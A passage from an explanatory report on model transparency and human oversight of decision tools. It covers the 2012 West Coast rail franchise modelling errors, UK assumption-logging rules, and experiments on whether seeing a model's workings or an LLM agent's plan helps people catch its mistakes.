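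Water agencies have kept using these methods. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* reports that Metropolitan, Inland Empire's partner in storing water for dry years, has used such methods since its 2010 plan. Metropolitan later paid RAND to test its 2015 plan with robust decision making. That study, finished in early 2020, described an early version of a monitoring system. Researchers have repeatedly compared the search algorithms on coverage, density and the simplicity of their rules, but as late as 2026 they still relied on ad hoc test cases that made the results hard to compare. Those measures don't show whether managers who see the rules make better decisions. The Inland Empire analysis runs to 2040, and more than half of that period has passed, so researchers could check whether the agency's reserve ever fell below the signpost and whether its managers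 then did what the adaptive plan required.

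## A failed rail franchise and the British rules on recording assumptions

In 2012, Britain's Department for Transport was choosing a company for the InterCity West Coast franchise, a contract to run trains between London, Birmingham, Manchester, Liverpool and Glasgow for more than 13 years. Unlike RAND's analysts, who told Inland Empire's water managers which assumptions their plan depended on, the department withheld its model from the train companies whose bids it was judging. It also hadn't checked the model properly itself. On 15 August it announced that First Group would take over from Virgin, which had run the line since 1997. Virgin went to court. While preparing the defence, officials found mistakes in the department's calculations, and on 3 October the government cancelled the competition.

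Sam Laidlaw, chief executive of the energy company Centrica, carried out the investigation behind the Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012). He sat on the department's board and had attended the meeting that approved the invitation to bid, so he wasn't a complete outsider, but his findings are harsh. The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, had access to the same evidence and was just as critical in *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012).

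### A model built for another job

The companies competed mainly on how much they would pay the government over the life of the franchise. A company could win by promising large payments in the later years, make a profit in the early ones, and abandon the franchise if the passengers it had forecast never appeared. To guard against this, the department could require the bidder's parent company to promise a loan to cover the operator's losses. A larger loan protected taxpayers better but cost the bidder more, and a company that couldn't provide the required loan was out of the competition.

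When the department invited bids in January 2012, it had no tool for calculating the loan and no time to build one. It did have the GDP Resilience Model. Under the new contract, the government would compensate the operator if the economy grew much more slowly than forecast, and officials had built the model to test that arrangement against 500 possible economic futures. They decided to use it for the loan as well:

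1. Each bidder forecasts its revenue and costs.
2. Atkins, a consultancy advising the department, adjusts forecasts that look too optimistic.
3. Officials run the adjusted forecasts through the 500 futures and count those in which the operator defaults.
4. If it defaults in more than 4.4% of them, or 22 futures, officials add a loan and increase it until the number falls to 22.

The National Audit Office found that nobody carried out extra checks on the model before its new use. Officials told Laidlaw's team that they had reviewed it internally, but the team found no record of an audit.

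### A loan in 2010 pounds

The model converted each bidder's forecasts into 2010 prices and gave the loan size in 2010 prices too. Officials read that figure as if it were in the prices of the year when the operator would need the loan.

Suppose prices rise by 3% a year and an operator is heading for a loss of £143 million in 2022. Between 2010 and 2022, prices rise by a factor of 1.03¹², or about 1.43, so the loss is £100 million in 2010 prices. Officials see "£100 million" and ask the parent company for a loan of that amount, which leaves £43 million of the 2022 loss uncovered. The table shows what happens if a loss of the same real size comes earlier or later.

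| Year of the loss | Loss in that year's money | Loan requested | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | £113 million | £100 million | £13 million |
| 2018 | £127 million | £100 million | £27 million |
| 2022 | £143 million | £100 million | £43 million |
| 2025 | £156 million | £100 million | £56 million |

The error was largest for losses late in the contract, when an operator that had already taken its profits would be most tempted to leave. The Laidlaw inquiry estimated that the model's figures were too low by nearly 50%. The National Audit Office cites a £252 million loan for First that should have been about £355 million, or 41% more. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the size of the error depends on when the losses fall.

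A second mistake concerned elasticity, or how strongly rail revenue responds to the economy. The model used 1.4, from the latest edition of the industry's forecasting handbook, but officials told bidders that they would adjust forecasts using 1.8, from the edition then in official use. If the economy ends up 10% smaller than forecast, revenue falls short by about 14% at an elasticity of 1.4 and about 17% at 1.8. The difference would wipe out most of the profit of an operator with a 5% margin.

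The accountants Ernst & Young calculated for the inquiry that using 1.8 in the model would have made some of the loans two to three times as large. With the loans the department requested, operators might have defaulted in about 150 of the 500 futures (30%) instead of 22. The department had reasons for using either figure, but by using both it asked for loans too small to meet its own 4.4% limit.

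### What the bidders could see

Bidders received a one-page "ready reckoner" instead of the model. Under it, a company with a 5% profit margin would need no loan if Atkins's adjustments came to no more than £160 million, spread evenly over the franchise. If the adjustments fell mostly near the end, the limit was £70 million. Above the limit, the loan would be 60% of the excess. A bidder expecting adjustments of £300 million could estimate a loan of £84 million or £138 million, depending on the timing. But it didn't know how much Atkins would adjust its forecasts, or in which years.

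Officials knew that this could lead to a legal challenge, and in March one asked colleagues whether to drop the loan requirement. They also feared a challenge if they released the model, because they had built it for internal use. It simplified costs and revenue, and it contained assumptions about operators' behaviour that the department didn't want to share. A bidder that knew those assumptions might have shaped its forecasts to fit them, so the department had some reason for caution. On 21 March, a board of senior officials decided to keep the model private and accept the legal risk.

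Laidlaw points out that even the full model wouldn't have let bidders predict their loans, since Atkins made its adjustments only after they had submitted their bids. But bidders could have used it to test the model's results, and a company that entered a £143 million loss in 2022 and got back a loan figure of £100 million would probably have asked why.

The department didn't follow the model either. On 27 June, its Contract Award Committee required loans of £40 million from Virgin and £140 million from First, on top of the £60 million already in First's bid. With Atkins's final adjustments, both the model and the ready reckoner gave zero for Virgin. The committee overrode the method described to bidders, partly because members thought it odd to demand so much from one company and nothing from the other. Senior officials and the minister later received papers stating that the loans kept the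 risk of default at 4.4%. The minister therefore approved the award believing that the loan amounts had been calculated, although the committee had chosen them.

By December 2012, the department had spent £8.9 million on running the competition, preparing its defence and paying for reviews. The legal news service Out-Law reported that reimbursing the four bidders would cost an estimated £40 million more. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee put the bill at £50 million "at the very least" in UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* (2013). Laidlaw took no view on whether another company would have won if the department had done the sums correctly.

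### An owner, an assurer and a log

The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to find out how departments checked their other models. His final report, HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance*, came out in March 2013 and listed "business-critical" models. A model is business-critical if it drives major funding decisions, if a department needs it to carry out its plans, or if an error in it could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage. Macpherson wanted each model on the list to have a named senior owner and checks in proportion to its risk.

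The UK government's *The Aqua Book* (2015) turned this into guidance for analysts, and the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) revises it. The 2025 edition divides the work between a commissioner who asks for the analysis, an analyst who does it, an assurer who checks it and an approver who confirms that the checks were adequate. One person may take several of these roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

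Analysts should also keep an assumptions log. Each entry should describe the assumption, estimate its effect and reliability, and record when and why somebody made it, who that was and who signed it off. An entry for the West Coast elasticity might have looked like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Rail revenue responds to the economy with an elasticity of 1.4 |
| Effect | With 1.8, some loans would be two to three times as large |
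| Reliability | Disputed: the new handbook gives 1.4, the one in official use 1.8 |
| Date | 15 December 2011 |
| Reason | To avoid overcompensating operators in a recession |
| Made by | The lead analyst on the model |
| Signed off by | The board's investment and commercial subcommittee |

The date and the sign-off are real. The estimate in the "effect" row comes from Ernst & Young's later work, but officials already knew of the problem. An internal paper, which Laidlaw's team believed dated from January 2012, warned that if revenue responded more strongly to the economy, the loans needed would probably be too large for bidders to provide. A log would have kept that warning beside the number. When the subcommittee approved 1.4, it knew that operators would be more likely to fail if the true figure was higher. But it approved the number for the compensation arrangement, before anyone had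 decided how to calculate the loan.

A signature on an assumption is therefore of limited use unless the log also states what the assumption is for. The 2025 edition partly addresses this by advising analysts who reuse a model to check whether its method and assumptions suit the new purpose. It lets departments choose any "appropriate governance group or stakeholder" to sign. Departments must keep the analyst and assurer separate, but they can depart from the recommended contents of the log if they explain why.

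### Nine years after the review

In *Financial modelling in government* (2022), the National Audit Office examined how well the rules were working. It surveyed 17 departments, which had 962 business-critical models in total, and studied 12 models closely in four departments. It also searched for public information on 75 models, a quarter of the total in those four departments.

| Public information | Models, out of 75 |
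|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Results | 24 |
| Assumptions | 14 |
| Details of uncertainties | 4 |
| The model itself | 0 |

These figures cover only what an outsider could find, so a model with nothing published could still have an excellent log inside the department. But the closer studies found that, even inside departments, some models had no assumptions log and some had only one analyst fully trained to run them. At the Department for Work and Pensions, staff forecasts relied on times for each administrative task, and the records didn't always show where those times came from.

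Checking was often less independent than the rules required. In most of the models studied, the analyst who checked the work belonged to the same team as the analyst who did it. In one department's 2020–21 accounts, the auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models. Colleagues within the modelling teams had reviewed the calculations and missed the errors, and there had been no independent review.

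Departments also tended to give decision-makers a single best estimate, usually after varying only a few of the main assumptions. Analysts blamed a lack of time, suitable software and demand from the people who used the results. One exception was the model of losses on three pandemic loan schemes for businesses, which gave a best estimate of £19.8 billion and a range from £14.6 billion to £25.4 billion. A minister who saw only the best estimate might not set aside enough money to cover losses at the top of the range.

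Even the Aqua Book lacked a clear owner. The Treasury had published it but didn't consider itself responsible for maintaining it, and the working group that wrote the book said it wasn't responsible for deciding when to revise it.

The rules did change some things. Every department surveyed kept a register of its important models, and the business department expected each to score at least 90% on a quality checklist. In *Reform of the rail franchising programme*, the National Audit Office found that the transport department was managing franchises better than in 2012. But it is unclear whether models contain fewer mistakes than before 2013, because nobody seems to have counted mistakes in a comparable way before and after.

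Departments' own checks still miss serious errors, such as the one the Department for Education made in its school funding allocations for 2024–25. The department then commissioned an outside review and published the findings, and the 2025 AQuA Book presents this as a good example of openness.

### Logs for models that nobody can read

The Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025) says a lot needed updating after ten years. The new edition covers artificial intelligence, which it usually treats as a black box, and commercial models whose owners keep the workings secret. Departments must assess the risk of an error in these models as they would for any other. The Government Analysis Function acknowledges that departments may struggle to make the analysis transparent, find the right experts and work out which safeguards are possible.

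An assumptions log can cover only part of such a model. Suppose a department uses a language model to sort 10,000 letters from the public into topics. An analyst can record which version she used, what instructions she gave it and how she chose the topics. She can't record why the model files a complaint about late trains under "staffing", because she doesn't know. The assurer would have to read a sample of the letters and count the mistakes, and repeat this whenever the supplier changed the model. The Government Analysis Function's *Resources* refers departments to other guidance on AI, which includes bias audits and monitoring of a model's continuing "health".

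### Who reads the log?

A sceptic could argue that people fill in assumption logs and nobody reads them, and the West Coast competition offers plenty of support for this view. The record of assumptions supplied with First's bid included unusually fast revenue growth in the first year, but only briefly and with no explanation of how much depended on it. Atkins noticed its importance on 22 June, about two days after officials had told First and Virgin what loans to expect. Internal audit was no more effective. Auditors reviewed the Contract Award Committee in May and June and concluded that its controls "operated effectively", but the committee departed from the published method on 27 June.

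Logs also take time that analysts could spend testing the model. A team can fill in every box, score over 90% and still state a loan in the wrong year's prices if nobody treats the price year as an assumption.

The best reply is that a log can be useful later, even if it isn't on the day somebody signs it. Its most important reader may be an outsider with a reason to look for faults, such as an auditor, a losing bidder or a new analyst. The model's everyday user, by contrast, may miss errors even when she can see all the workings. Departments told the National Audit Office that missing documentation was one thing that made independent review difficult. A team at the tax authority reviews a small sample of the department's important models each year, which gives analysts elsewhere in the department a reason to keep records that a stranger can follow.

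The Laidlaw inquiry shows which faults an outsider can find without a log. Ernst & Young could find the inflation error because the calculation was still in the model. But Laidlaw couldn't establish exactly when officials had decided to use the model for the loans, or who had made the decision. Only months after the committee meeting on 27 June, his team interviewed all 14 people who had attended, and they gave conflicting accounts of how the committee had arrived at £140 million and £40 million. The short draft minutes didn't help, and officials had replaced them with an even shorter final version.

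## Experiments on whether seeing inside a model improves judgement

Ernst & Young found the inflation error in the West Coast model because they were looking for faults and could read the calculation. A planner, by contrast, uses a model to make a decision, and seeing inside the model helps her only if she then follows it when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong. Researchers have run experiments to test whether people do this, using tasks with known right answers, which real planning seldom provides. The results conflict, and some displays made people worse at catching mistakes.

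### Readable models and proven ones

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read. She objects to the common practice of keeping a black box and adding a second model to explain it. If the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

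Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial formula that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the formula would see the omission and allow for it. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is just as accurate.

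Rudin thinks a readable model can usually be as accurate as any other, though people often assume otherwise, when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as ages and prices, rather than the pixels of a photograph. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, she found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Performance improved much more when the team read its models, noticed false assumptions about the data and corrected them.

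The opposing argument is strongest in medicine, where doctors often know that a treatment works before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. On this view, a hospital should judge a system by whether it has beaten the alternatives in careful tests of the task it will perform. A hospital that insists on a readable model when a black box finds more tumours will miss some it could have found.

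Supporters of readable models and their opponents draw different lessons from a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction fitted the data because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Supporters worry that a hospital might treat asthmatics as low-risk and send them home, and argue that a doctor who could read the model could correct it. Opponents reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under existing treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question, such as whom to send home. The Department for Transport made a similar mistake with its GDP model.

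Other papers take intermediate positions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the Hastings Center Report, accepts that explanations of black boxes are only approximate, but argues that they can still make doctors who work with AI more accurate. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) would rather have experts check a system's predictions against real outcomes, or use a readable model where possible.

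Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone can measure a tool's accuracy. A hospital can compare thousands of scans with later diagnoses, but a town that evacuates once in a generation has no comparable record. The argument from proven accuracy is therefore much weaker for most planning tools than for medical ones. Rudin's position is also incomplete, because a judge who is able to notice an omission may still miss it.

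### Pricing flats with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on what people notice, with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from one of two versions of a model. The simpler version used two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while the other used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the model's answer. Everybody saw the same facts about each flat, and the two versions gave the same rounded price for almost all of them, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

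In the first experiment, participants practised on ten flats and learned what each had sold for. For each of 12 new flats, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group did the task without a model.

The researchers used the last two flats to test who would correct the model when its price was wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued it at $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom, although few buyers would pay that much for two extra bathrooms.

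People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did. When pricing the three-bathroom flat, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Did people who saw the formula correct the three-bathroom flat less? |
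|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, nearer the US norm | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before they heard about the model | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about unusual flats | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input formula did worse than those who saw any of the other three presentations. They were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them and made the largest errors in pricing ordinary flats. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the results they had planned to look for. But it fits Lee's old complaint that city planners couldn't follow complicated models, and it suggests that publishing every equation could leave planners worse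 off than publishing none.

In the first experiment, participants rated their confidence in the two-input formula a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than their confidence in the eight-input black box, but they didn't follow the formula any more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a similar result from 1994, when Bauhs and Cooke reported that information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

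### Did the formula overwhelm people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who were studying the formula had less attention left for the flat. They also considered that each group may have stayed close to its own earlier guess of the model's prediction, which participants in the first two experiments could see while they chose a final price. People who knew the formula guessed high because it would add $350,000 for every bathroom, while people who could not see the formula guessed low because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

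The third experiment didn't separate these explanations. Guessing a price first may have made participants look at the flat more carefully, but it also gave them a different number to stay close to. The fourth experiment therefore left out this guess. People who saw the formula still corrected the model less, so the earlier guesses can't be the whole explanation. When a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, everyone corrected the price more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

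This is good evidence that the formula made people overlook something. It is weaker evidence that the cause was too much information, because the fourth experiment used only the two-input formula, and two multiplications are not much to take in. The formula may instead have drawn people's attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from bedrooms, which it didn't mention, and the red message would have corrected that too.

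The model mispriced the three-bathroom flat because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, not because of either number in its formula. The $350,000 worked well for ordinary flats, and reducing it to fix this one would have underpriced the others. Participants had to notice that something was missing, as with the neutral canal that the Strategy Development Assistant might not have listed. A neat list of what the model did include may have made this harder.

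The researchers, though, benefited from being able to read the formula. They used it to work out where the model would fail and designed the three-bathroom flat accordingly, while their participants were estimating what a flat was worth. A planning department could divide the work in the same way, with one person looking for cases where the model fails before anybody relies on it, and writing warnings about those cases.

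### Choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles

Other experiments had better results with displays that gave reasons for each recommendation. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Participants completed three sets of eight missions. In each set, Plan A was wrong three times because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence message.

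The amount of information on the display differed between sets. The most basic version showed only the plan, such as which vehicle would search which area. The next also explained the plan, using text and a wheel-shaped chart to show how factors such as speed and coverage affected the software's choice. The fullest version also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

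*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports how often people made the right choice. The figures in the first column are calculated from the improvements given in the review, and the last row combines the five correct and three incorrect recommendations in each set.

| | Plan only | Plan and reasoning | Plan, reasoning and uncertainty |
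|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Right choices, out of 8 missions | about 5.5 | about 6.4 | about 6.9 |

Accepting Plan A every time would have produced five right choices, and people who saw only the plan did little better than that. Seeing the reasoning helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Adding the statement of uncertainty raised correct rejections by another 14 points and left correct acceptances almost unchanged, which is close to what a designer would hope for. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or decision time.

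The participants also trusted the software's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the most basic one, although the recommendations were wrong equally often in every set. They rejected more bad plans as well, so a questionnaire alone would have given the false impression that the display only made them more trusting. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, an article on brain measurements of trust, describes a similar result from a simulated drone swarm. Trust that came mainly from the drones' reliability made people rely on them more, while trust that came from transparency led to more correct rejections.

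Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which software recommended routes for a convoy. People accepted fewer bad routes when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. This improvement disappeared when it also showed how many hours old the report was. A planner has good reason to want the age of a report, as the Minab strike suggests, but she can't tell from "1 hour" whether fog usually clears in that time. A note that the fog had probably lifted might have been more useful.

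In an experiment by Stowers and colleagues, one of those in Bhaskara's review, the software displayed a message that the length of a search was uncertain and that the plan assumed "the man will be found quickly". A planner who knew that the man was hiding in a forest could have seen that the plan relied on a bad assumption. People accepted good recommendations most often with this display but also rated it the least usable. Stowers and colleagues didn't report whether either difference was statistically significant.

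A later systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found indications that people perform better when software gives reasons for its proposals. According to the review, a well-designed display should not increase workload, but results vary between tasks.

The results for flats and vehicles may differ partly because only the vehicle explanations changed from case to case. The formula for pricing flats stayed the same, so nothing in it alerted people to a strange flat. The reasons for choosing a vehicle were specific to the mission, and the statement about fog pointed to a particular weakness. The vehicle software was also wrong in three missions out of eight, so people had more reason to look for mistakes than they did after ten ordinary flats.

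### Letting people adjust a forecast

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite earlier research in which people resisted leaving decisions entirely to an algorithm but were more willing to use one if they could review and perhaps change its predictions. This supports Russ and Valente's decision to keep an override in the Strategy Development Assistant. But even if people use a forecast more when they can adjust it, their adjustments may make it less accurate.

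The experiments on flat prices show both effects, because everyone with a model could depart from its price. On ordinary flats, these people were more accurate than people without a model, but less accurate than if they had copied the model's price. On a flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced, their adjusted prices were more accurate than the model's. People who had not seen the model were still more accurate, probably because its high price had influenced the others.

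Whether letting people adjust a model's answer raises accuracy overall depends on what they would do otherwise. Suppose the model is wrong by $100,000 on average, people working alone are wrong by $200,000, and people who adjust the model's answer are wrong by $140,000. If nobody may change the model's answer, 40 people in 100 use it. If they may change it, 80 use it.

fixed forecast: 0.4 × $100,000 + 0.6 × $200,000 = $160,000

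adjustable forecast: 0.8 × $140,000 + 0.2 × $200,000 = $152,000

Here the adjustable forecast is slightly better, even though every user makes the model's answer worse on average. If the adjusters were wrong by more than $150,000, the fixed forecast would be better. An organisation that can require its staff to use the model doesn't benefit from their extra willingness to use it, so letting them adjust the forecast only makes it less accurate.

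A rule could limit each adjustment to, say, $50,000. This would prevent large mistakes on ordinary flats, but it would also stop anyone from taking $700,000 off the flat with two spare bathrooms. A better rule might allow a large change if the planner records a reason, such as "more bathrooms than bedrooms". Developers could later use these reasons to improve the model.

These results also complicate the argument from proven accuracy, since a model that does well alone may do badly when a person uses it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a medical example in which members of the public used leading language models to identify a condition and decide what to do about it. They did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people who used whatever they normally would. A hospital or planning office therefore needs to test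 the person and the tool together.

The experiments on flats and vehicles didn't let people change an assumption, which is different from changing an answer. There is little direct evidence on changing assumptions, apart from studies in which people edit a language model's plan. Afroogh and colleagues describe a review of 34 explanation systems by Hoffman, who found that features for interacting with a system and adapting it helped understanding most, but that designers used them least. This favours editable assumptions, though better understanding doesn't guarantee better decisions, as the people who understood the two-input formula showed.

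### Passages to check and explanations to believe

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help people find errors. Participants checked answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, and about 30% were wrong. One group received the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third an explanation written by a language model.

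For example, one article reported that feeding predators elsewhere reduced their raids on birds' nests from 53% to 22%. The false answer claimed a 35% rise in breeding success. Readers shown the relevant paragraph can compare the numbers, but those shown an explanation can do so only if it includes them.

People with the three paragraphs were faster than people with the whole article and about as accurate. People with explanations were also fast, but accepted more answers and missed more errors. There were preliminary signs that this problem was worse for complex answers, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people may need the full article for those.

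The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer. Its explanations sometimes gave reasons against a wrong answer anyway, but a model instructed to look for faults might have helped people more. The result still applies to many planning tools, because they also recommend a plan and then justify it.

Blanchard and colleagues found the same pattern in their review of other studies. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticeable inconsistencies, but explanations alone could make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it.

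In one study, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Specific descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising, and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. The red message about bathrooms worked in a similar way, because it identified the unusual flat and what was odd about it. A planning tool could warn that its travel times are unreliable on mountain roads, which would help a planner more than a reminder on every page to check the results.

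### Asking for details, and having time to read them

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using a task much like Mercado's. Students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each mission, and the software's recommendation was right 80% of the time. A detailed display showed how the software had scored each vehicle, including which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

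Suppose the software gives the first vehicle a travel time of 20 minutes and the second 25. The map shows rain on the first vehicle's route, which adds 8 minutes, but the chart has no rain symbol. A student who compares the map with the chart can work out that the first vehicle will take 28 minutes. She must then decide whether the mistake matters, because fuel or the risk of discovery might count for more than time. The researchers included some missions in which the software made a mistake but still recommended the right vehicle, so that students couldn't just reject its advice whenever they found an error.

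When students could choose, they asked for the detailed display on 41% of missions, more often on those that seemed difficult. They were no more accurate than when the researchers chose the display for them. Higher stakes did not change how often they asked, even though a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. If a tool hides details until somebody asks, a planner has to suspect a problem first, and she may get a case wrong that looks easy, like the flat with three bathrooms.

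In this study, the detailed display made decisions faster but did not improve accuracy, even when every student saw it. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results with their earlier studies of the same task, they found that the display improved accuracy, reduced decision time and workload, and raised trust. The combined result is better evidence than one study, and suggests a real benefit that is small enough for a single experiment to miss.

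They also report that, in earlier research, detailed displays did not make up for the harm that high time pressure did to accuracy, or for the harm from multitasking. This is plausible, because finding the missing rain symbol means comparing a chart with a map. A planner can read "dense fog" in a second but may need a minute to find out whether the software has allowed for it.

A planner who can't check every recommendation would benefit more from knowing which ones depend on doubtful assumptions than from having full details of them all. The Air Force's battle managers received ten plans in eight seconds, and a longer explanation of each would have given them more to read in the same time.

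### From students and online workers to planners

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or members of the public, and some had little reason to try hard. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a fixed fee of between $1 and $2.50, regardless of how well people priced the flats. A planner who has to defend her decision at a meeting might look more closely, and she also knows more about the subject. An estate agent would probably notice that a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms is odd, even without a red message.

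But expertise doesn't remove the limits on attention. The officers who tested CADET had read planning tables throughout their careers and still had trouble with the ones it produced. Professionals can probably also overlook an unusual case while studying a model's workings, though the experiments can't show how often. The sizes of the effects are even less likely to carry over. A 14-point gain in correct rejections, for instance, came from people choosing between two plans, one of which was known to be right.

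The experiments also gave people unusually good chances to learn. Tatasciore's student participants completed 150 missions and found out after each one whether they and the software had chosen correctly. A water manager may wait 20 years to learn whether a plan worked, and will probably have left the job by then.

Errors were common in the experiments as well. The software was wrong in 20% of Tatasciore's missions and 38% of Mercado's, and Irons and colleagues made about 30% of their answers wrong. Researchers need many errors to measure how well people catch them, but a tool bought by an organisation will probably be wrong less often. As with the best of the Air Force's tools, a planner might see so few bad recommendations that she stops reading the reasons. A trial with professionals would therefore need to run for weeks with only a few planted errors. The time and expense may be why researchers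 so often test students for an hour instead.

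## Plans drafted by language models and checked by their users

In the experiments on flats and vehicles, people accepted, rejected or adjusted a recommendation. A language model can write a whole plan in plain English and then carry it out through other software, for example by booking flights or paying bills. Developers call such a system an agent. It can stop after writing the plan so that the user can review and edit it before any step is carried out. In experiments, users often approved faulty plans, even though they could read them without learning a formula or a military table and could correct them by typing. Unlike older tools, a language model may also list assumptions that played no part in its plan.

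### Six errands in a simulation

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this arrangement with 248 people recruited online. Each person used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to work through six simulated errands. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each errand, turned each main step into a single action, such as buying currency, and carried out the actions in order.

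Half the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the rest had to take it as written. In each half, some people could check every action before the agent took it, and send it back with comments or replace it with their own. For the others, the agent ran by itself. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

At the planning stage, participants were asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and answered yes or no. He and colleagues graded each plan from 1 to 5, including any edits the participant had made. They counted trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted one graded lower. The table shows the range of this calibration score across the four groups, followed by a comparison of results when the agent worked alone and when users took part in both stages.

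| Errand | Draft plan | Calibrated trust in the plan | Correct results, agent alone | Correct results, user in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Faulty | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | Faulty | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Set weekday alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights to Amsterdam and back | Correct | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
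| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

Each group's average score for calibrated trust was 50% or 51%. Someone who trusted all six drafts as written would score 50%, so participants seem to have trusted nearly all the drafts. Being able to edit the plan made no reliable difference to the scores.

Editing the plan made people's trust less well calibrated in the alarm task. The draft was already correct, and some people's edits introduced errors, lowering its average grade from 5 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. For example, a person who deleted the step that cancelled Thursday's morning alarm but still trusted the plan would count as miscalibrated.

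Involving users did not reliably improve the results either. The agent got 54% of errands right by itself and 56% with users involved in both stages, a difference that could easily be chance. Editing the plan helped a little with the currency trades but made results worse for the alarms. Checking each action helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Comparing an itinerary with the request is probably easier for users than spotting a fault in a plan for producing one.

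People who could edit the plan found the work more demanding and frustrating, and were less confident in the plan. The calibration scores do not show that their confidence was lower mainly for faulty plans, where lower confidence would be useful.

The scoring has a weakness because He and colleagues asked people about the outcome but compared their answers with the plan's grade. In the credit card errand, the agent working alone paid off the card correctly 78% of the time despite the fault in its plan, so most people who trusted the plan were right about the outcome but counted as miscalibrated. In the trip to Japan, people who trusted the plan counted as calibrated, although the agent alone nearly always failed. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing people's trust in the execution with the actual result. It averaged 64–66% in all four groups, so involving users didn't improve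 this measure either.

The study also can't separate the effect of a faulty plan from the effect of high stakes, because all three faulty drafts were for errands that people considered riskier.

### The lost currency trade

The first errand shows why a plausible plan can be hard to repair. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The draft had two main steps:

1. Log in to the account.
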